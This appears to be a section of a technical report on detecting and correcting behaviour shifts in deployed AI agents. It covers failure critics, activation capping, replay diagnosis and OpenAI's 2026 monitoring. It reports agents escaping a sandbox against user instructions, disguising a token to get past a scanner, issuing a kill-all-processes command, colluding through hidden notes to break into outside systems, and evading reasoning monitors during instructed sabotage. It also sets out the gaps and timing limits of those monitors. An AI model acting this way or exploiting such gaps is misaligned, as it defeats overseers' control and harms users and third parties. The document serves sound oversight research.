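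Even a monitor that predicts failure well can make an agent worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic model to predict whether an agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the software either undid the latest action and let the agent retry, or added a warning to the context. On HotpotQA, neither response improved on the agent alone:

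| Agent's model | Success without the critic | Success with the critic, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 50–55% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70% | 67–70% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 35–39% |

The explanation is that an intervention can rescue a failing run but also disrupt a good one. Let p be the share of runs that fail without the critic, r the share of those that succeed with it, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that fail with it. Then

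change in success = p · r − (1 − p) · d

Intervening raises the success rate only if p > d / (r + d), where p is the share of runs that would fail without help, r is the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it causes to fail. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, with r = 12% and d = 56%. The failure rate was above the threshold of 0.56/0.68 = 82%, so the critic should help. On the full set of tasks, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The estimate of d is rough because the pilot had only 50 tasks, and the agent solved about five of them in each pass without help.

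Almost all the harm on HotpotQA came from interventions at the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. After the interruption, it often dropped that answer and started an unnecessary search. Such early interruptions are less of a concern with a policy-shift monitor, which needs some normal steps before it can raise an alarm. The agents had at most 15 actions, so the size of the loss may differ in long episodes.

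But better prediction alone would not have solved the problem. If the critic had intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, the success rate would have risen by only 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11 points. When failures are harmless and compute is cheap, a second attempt may be better than a correction partway through.

Dubey's result was better because the fixed rules flagged no correct run, so d in the formula was zero and every rescue was a net gain. Automatic rollback is much harder to justify with a monitor for rare shifts, which in the earlier example raised seven true alarms and about 500 false ones. If rollback repairs 45% of the flagged shifts, it saves about three episodes, but spoiling three of the 500 healthy episodes (0.6%) would cancel that gain. It could still be worthwhile if each shift does far more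 damage than a failed task.

The average change in success is not enough to judge a response. Five extra successes per 100 runs could mean that the response rescued five runs and disrupted none, or that it rescued 30 and disrupted 25. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) distinguishes these cases by continuing runs from the same point with and without a recovery step, which was a fresh observation of the surroundings. The step's value depended on the error, the timing and the run.

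Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, report mixed results for a gentler response. Their "companion" checks an agent every two steps and adds guidance to its context if it seems to be looping, drifting or stuck. One version asks a language model for an assessment, and the other uses an activation probe. They tested both with Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, on six reasoning tasks with three runs per condition. The figures are effect sizes for quality, measured in standard deviations:

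| Task | Language-model companion | Probe companion |
|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Consciousness | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Startup design | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Database decision | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | +0.77 | +0.73 |

Khan and Khan's results for individual tasks don't support their conclusion that companions help on open-ended and loop-prone tasks but not on structured ones. Both companions lowered quality on one of the two loop-prone tasks (the Ship of Theseus) and raised it on one of the two structured tasks (algorithm design). Each condition had only three runs, and the model graded its own work. In some runs, the companion never intervened and quality still matched or exceeded the baseline, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. Guidance brought no measured improvement on two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

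### Activation capping

An operator who runs the model can change its activations directly. Lu and colleagues did this with the Assistant Axis, the direction that measures how closely a model keeps to its usual character. At each chosen layer, activation capping replaces the activation h with

h − v · min( h · v − τ, 0 )

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection h · v is at least τ, the minimum is zero, so the activation h stays the same. Otherwise, the formula moves h along v until its projection equals τ.

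In the earlier two-number example, v = (0.6, −0.8). Suppose τ = 1. A normal answer at (5, 2) has a projection of 1.4, which is above τ, so capping leaves it unchanged. An answer in character at (2, 6) has a projection of −3.6, which is 4.6 below τ. Capping adds 4.6 · v and moves it to (4.76, 2.32), where the projection is 1.

Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token, in eight of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. They set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of projections from a large set of normal and in-character answers. This is about the average for normal answers, so capping probably alters many of them slightly.

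Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tried to obtain them by assigning the model a character. Scores on four ability tests hardly changed, and some rose slightly. The researchers chose the layers and the cap using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. Without capping, the models gave harmful answers to 65–89% of such prompts, so after a 60% cut they would still give harmful answers to roughly a quarter to a third.

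Capping can help only if the bad behaviour lies along the chosen direction. Lu and colleagues did not test capping on frontier models or models trained to reason.

Wang and colleagues compared reminders on Qwen3-14B with a related method, which pushes activations back along the direction that DART uses for detection. At the best layer and strength, the push stopped the injected action and kept the user's task going in 68% of cases, compared with 52% for a reminder. At early and late layers, it worked in only 5 of 111 attempts. The push also leaves nothing in the transcript to show a reviewer that anyone intervened.

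### Human approval and stopping

It is better to require a person's approval for irreversible actions only after an alarm than throughout the run. Asking a person to approve every action would defeat the purpose of an agent, and even reviewing only the irreversible ones would have meant an average of 17 decisions per run in Canale and Soulis's shop. The person should see the original instruction and the reason for the alarm as well as the proposed action, because a single deletion can look reasonable by itself.

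Software outside the model must enforce both approval and stopping, because an instruction in the chat does not reliably stop an agent, as the OpenClaw incident showed. To stop the agent, the software should block further tool calls and cancel commands already in progress. Stopping doesn't undo earlier damage, and it can leave a job half done, for example with only some of a database's records converted.

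### Finding the cause by replay

Replay can show which part of the context caused the change. The operator restores the agent to the step where the change began, edits one part of the context and reruns the agent to see whether it behaves differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that claims about such causes need this kind of test, because a reader of the transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened at the same time.

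*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes the version that needs the least compute, which examines only the next action. The model generates several possible actions from the original context and several from the edited one, and the software runs none of them. This avoids side effects but can't show whether an edit has a lasting effect. Testing that requires running a copy of the agent for several steps in an isolated environment.

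The operator's edit to the context depends on the suspected cause. If the agent seems to have lost a rule, the operator restores it. If a tool result may contain a planted instruction, *AgentSentry* (2026) compares the agent's behaviour in four contexts, pairing the user's request (present or masked) with the tool result (original or cleaned). If the agent still proposes the suspicious action when the request is masked, but not when the tool result is cleaned, the tool result is probably the cause.

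Every edited replay also needs an unedited copy for comparison. Agents vary from run to run, and in Canale and Soulis's tests, 27.7% of replays from a randomly chosen step succeeded with no correction. A second control adds neutral text of the same length as the restored rule, to check whether any added text would change the agent's behaviour.

The restored state may also differ from the original in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, then restored them and repeated a fixed series of actions. With a 5% tool failure rate, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the live run, and with a 20% rate, 20 did. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool failed. Restored copies of the same state agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the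 problem. Saving that position removed every difference.

### The repository agent, worked through

Suppose an agent told to tidy a repository has made 20 edits and run the tests after each. Its software then compacts the context. The agent reads a file containing an old note from a developer, "tests are slow, run them at the end", and makes edits 21 to 24 without testing.

In the monitor's model, the agent skips the tests after 5% of edits in acceptable episodes and after 80% of edits following a shift. Each skipped test run therefore adds log(0.80/0.05) = 2.77 to the CUSUM, which was at zero after edit 20. The sum reaches 8.3 after three skips and 11.1 after four. The threshold is 8.7, so the alarm sounds on the fourth skip, when the agent proposes edit 25 without having tested edit 24. The estimated onset is edit 21.

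The software holds edit 25 and saves the context and files. A reviewing model confirms that the agent is still deleting code and that the user never allowed it to skip the tests, which rules out a change of phase or a permitted exception. If the user had given permission, the false alarm would have used one model call and caused a short wait.

There are two suspects, because the compaction summary has lost the testing rule and the old note discourages testing. The operator restores the context from just after edit 21. Later contexts contain more untested edits, which the agent might imitate. The model then generates 20 possible next actions from each of four versions:

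| Context after edit 21 | Next action runs the tests |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 of 20 |
| Developer's note removed | 3 of 20 |
| Neutral sentence added to the summary | 2 of 20 |
| Testing rule restored to the summary | 19 of 20 |

With the rule restored, the agent runs the tests in 19 of 20 samples, while removing the note makes almost no difference. Rolling back without changing the context would probably fail, because the agent runs the tests in only 2 of 20 samples from that context. If removing the note had brought the testing back instead, the operator would have withheld the file and checked who wrote it.

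The operator now runs the tests on the current files. They fail, so the operator returns both the files and the context to the point just after edit 21 and puts the rule back in the summary. The agent tests edit 21, which passes, and redoes the other three edits, running the tests after each. If the operator's tests had passed, the agent could have kept its edits and continued with the rule restored.

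The operator resets the CUSUM to zero and adds the testing rule to the list that software checks after every compaction. For the next ten edits, the agent needs a person's approval to send changes to the team's shared copy. If the agent skips the tests again while the rule is in its context, the diagnosis was incomplete and the operator stops the episode.

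## What operators of deployed agents can use today

In 2026 OpenAI published several accounts of the monitors it runs on working agents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first major change, which followed problems with a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff using the model internally saw behaviour that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, added a monitor that follows whole episodes, and later restored limited access.

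### Two incidents before the pause

In one incident, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a pull request (a proposed change) on GitHub. The model ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but after an hour this one found a vulnerability and opened a public pull request. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other contestants had already read it, which no rollback could have undone, and six later record submissions cite it.

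In the other incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran an evaluation. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran. It told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

A CUSUM has plenty of time to detect an hour of attempts to leave a sandbox, provided its score counts them. In the second incident, software can also log the scanner's block. An operator could treat a blocked action like a compaction and raise the assumed chance of a shift for the next few steps.

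Later tests suggest how often agents try to get around an obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes runs that begin just after the agent meets one. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the obstacle in 5% of runs when a reviewing model had denied an action, and in 64% when the obstacle was a warning or an access error. Astra did so in 0% and 19% of runs, respectively. Most of the warnings concerned low-stakes matters, and the tests left out the safeguards that customers' agents have.

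### The monitor for whole episodes

The new monitor checks the episode as it develops for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and trained the model to remember them better.

To test the safeguards, the company replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and reviewers judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. The company published no detection rate, false-alarm rate or detection delay for this test. The replays could also differ from the originals, so some may have contained no misaligned actions.

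The low severity ratings may also be too low. In one missed case, the agent's commands kept hanging, so it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it ran. If the rating reflects that lucky outcome, it understates how serious the missed action was.

### Gaps in coverage

In March 2026, OpenAI was already using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, to monitor its internal coding agents. The monitor covered about 99.9% of their traffic, including reasoning and tool calls, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor detected agents disguising commands to get past other monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet, but no sabotage or deliberate underperformance in real use.

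One of these cases looks like a policy shift. A user, apparently a script, sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time. The agent eventually began to write instructions meant to hijack the user, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this was more likely confusion than a serious attack. A monitor that compared the agent's new replies with its earlier ones would probably have detected the change either way.

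Other agents had less supervision. Some running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months beforehand by leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had focused its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run with tools. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards then protecting its public products would have prevented the break-in. Coverage therefore seems to have mattered more than detector quality. A monitor that scores each episode separately could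 also miss a plan that several agents carry out together.

After the incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and extended its monitoring, which now works in stages:

1. Activation classifiers, a kind of probe, run at every token the model produces.
2. If they flag something, automated investigators that use more compute examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity.
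3. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern.
4. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, although the share varies widely between workloads. Running the investigators on everything would probably use far more, but they can examine only what the first stage flags. In Dubey's simulation, a similar arrangement lost more than half of the detections.

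The time limits suit a long campaign better than a single destructive act. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds completes 180 steps in 30 minutes, and 360 if the alert and the review each take the full half-hour. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so it would end long before either time limit.

### What Astra's customers get

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced similar monitoring for all external use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". The monitor reads the agent's reasoning, its actions and the rest of the conversation. What it can do after an alarm depends on how the customer connects to the model, as OpenAI explains in the system card:

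| Connection | What the monitor sees | What it can do after a serious alarm |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex | The whole conversation | Pause or end it; the user can sometimes review and resume |
| Responses API, with stored reasoning or a connection that stays open | The whole conversation | End it, with no way to resume |
| Responses API, with separate requests | Each request on its own | Send an alert if the customer has set this up |
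| Chat Completions API | Nothing | Nothing |

The Chat Completions API is exempt because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. The system can't link separate requests, so customers who send them get no monitoring of the whole episode. These customers have to keep the full record themselves or choose a connection that preserves the conversation.

A false alarm can also end a long job. OpenAI warns that the system may flag legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. API customers should therefore save the agent's progress regularly so that a new episode can resume from the last save.

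This monitor runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Codex has a separate check called Auto-review, in which a second model examines certain commands before they run outside the sandbox. The software blocks those the model judges unsafe. Auto-review can stop a dangerous deletion even if the agent's behaviour has not otherwise changed.

OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to detect misuse by customers in higher-risk settings. When a classifier flags possible misuse, the system stops sending text to the user while a second check tests whether the content is harmful. OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

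### No published change-point test

OpenAI's descriptions of these monitors don't mention a change-point test within an episode. The misalignment monitors check whether an agent is exceeding its instructions, which requires no baseline of earlier behaviour. So they can catch an agent that misbehaves from the first step, but they may miss minor departures that build up slowly and never look serious enough to flag at any one moment.

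A CUSUM could use the monitor's ratings as its score. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI had each model write the last turn of a real conversation and rated that turn's misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra's turn scored 1 or 2 (minor) in 13.6% of tasks and 3 or higher (serious) in 0.063%. If a detector for these serious cases had a 5% false-alarm rate, nearly all its alarms would be false because the cases are so rare.

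Minor ratings are common enough to monitor by counting them. Suppose a shift raises their share from 13.6% to 50% of turns. Each minor rating then adds 1.30 to the CUSUM and each clean turn subtracts 0.55, so the CUSUM rises by an average of 0.38 per turn. With the threshold of 8.7 used earlier for 300 steps, detection takes about 23 turns. Minor ratings probably cluster within episodes, so an operator would have to set the threshold from complete normal episodes.

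Two tests of OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, are more relevant to changes partway through an episode. In the first, the user's permissions or the scope of the task changed during the work. The agents responded properly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which the permission change was explicit.

The second test gave an agent a series of related tasks whose limits often changed without notice. OpenAI found moderate violations in 8.6% of runs with seven tasks and 19.7% of runs with twelve. Some increase is expected because longer runs have more opportunities for violations, but if every task carried the same independent risk, the seven-task rate would imply about 14% for twelve tasks. The remaining increase could mean that agents lose track of limits as the work goes on, but it could also be chance. Any operator can run this kind of test because it doesn't need access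 to the model's internals.

Anthropic used activation methods, including sparse autoencoder features, to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 as part of an alignment assessment, which is a different task from raising alarms during a customer's episode.

### How far the reasoning can be trusted

OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on the agent's written reasoning, and Astra's is less informative than its predecessor's because it is often shorter and leaves out evidence that a monitor needs. Astra is also better at controlling its written reasoning. OpenAI tested whether models followed instructions about the form or content of their reasoning. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. When told not to reason about a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

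The company also told agents to do a real coding task while secretly carrying out sabotage, such as disabling a monitor. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. A monitor that read the whole episode caught almost all successful sabotage, but it was designed to catch as much as possible with little concern for false alarms. The production system sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority that pages the security team. The production system's result is more relevant to an operator, because a real alarm has to work within a false-alarm budget.

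These agents were following instructions to hide, so the results do not show how often Astra would hide unprompted. The results also showed no sign that it could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and it could not secretly complete tasks that needed written reasoning.

### What access to the model changes

An operator's choice of monitor depends on who runs the model and who runs the tools:

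| | Developer of a closed model | Company running an open-weight model | Customer using an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and results | Yes, if they pass through its service | Yes | Yes, for tools it runs itself |
| Full written reasoning | Yes | Yes | Not from OpenAI |
| Activations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Token probabilities | Yes | Yes | Depends on the provider |
| Reported cost | About 20% of monitored inference compute for OpenAI's staged system | Under 1 ms per step for Dubey's telemetry monitor; 8 ms for HACKTRACE's probes | Under 1 ms per step for telemetry; one model call for each judgement |
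| Can an alarm come before an irreversible action? | Yes, if the service holds the action for a check | Yes, if its software holds the action | Yes, for tools it runs itself |

A company running an open-weight model can use nearly every method described so far, since most of the activation studies tested open-weight models. It can also save the agent's state for replays and log any change to the weights. An 8-millisecond wait before each action would hardly slow the agent. Collecting labelled examples and normal episodes is likely to be a bigger burden, and the company must do it again when it changes models.

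API customers lack a valuable signal because they can't see the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. But a customer whose own software runs the tools can check every call before executing it, while a provider's monitor that works alongside the agent may flag a call only after it has run. The customer's software itself has to enforce any block, as the OpenClaw incident showed.

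The main cost for such a customer is the judge. In an episode of 300 steps of 1,000 tokens each, a judge that rereads the whole record after every step processes about 45 million tokens. Rereading it after every tenth step takes 4.7 million. If there are 17 irreversible actions, as in Canale and Soulis's shop, and they come halfway through on average, checking only those takes about 2.6 million. Providers may charge less for text the model has recently read, but the three options still rank in the same order.

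Telemetry requires much less compute, and cloud companies already recommend collecting it. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises recording each agent's behaviour for two to four weeks to establish a baseline. The measures include how often the agent uses each tool, how many rounds of reasoning it needs and how often it hands work to a person. The guidance recommends sending unusual behaviour to human review and escalating security problems immediately.

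This practice is recommended but has no published detection results. Its baselines describe an agent's behaviour across many episodes, so they could show that it skips tests more often this month than last, but a daily average could hide one episode in which it stopped testing at step 200. An operator can reuse the same records for a test that looks for changes within an episode, if they cover enough episodes. An agent that runs once a day produces only 14 to 28 episodes in two to four weeks, and the operator needs 59 to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

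AWS also advises updating the baseline weekly for agents that are still changing and monthly or less often for stable ones. Updating prevents many false alarms after legitimate changes, but it can also make a slow deterioration part of the baseline. An operator can guard against this by also keeping the original baseline and reading a sample of episodes before each update.
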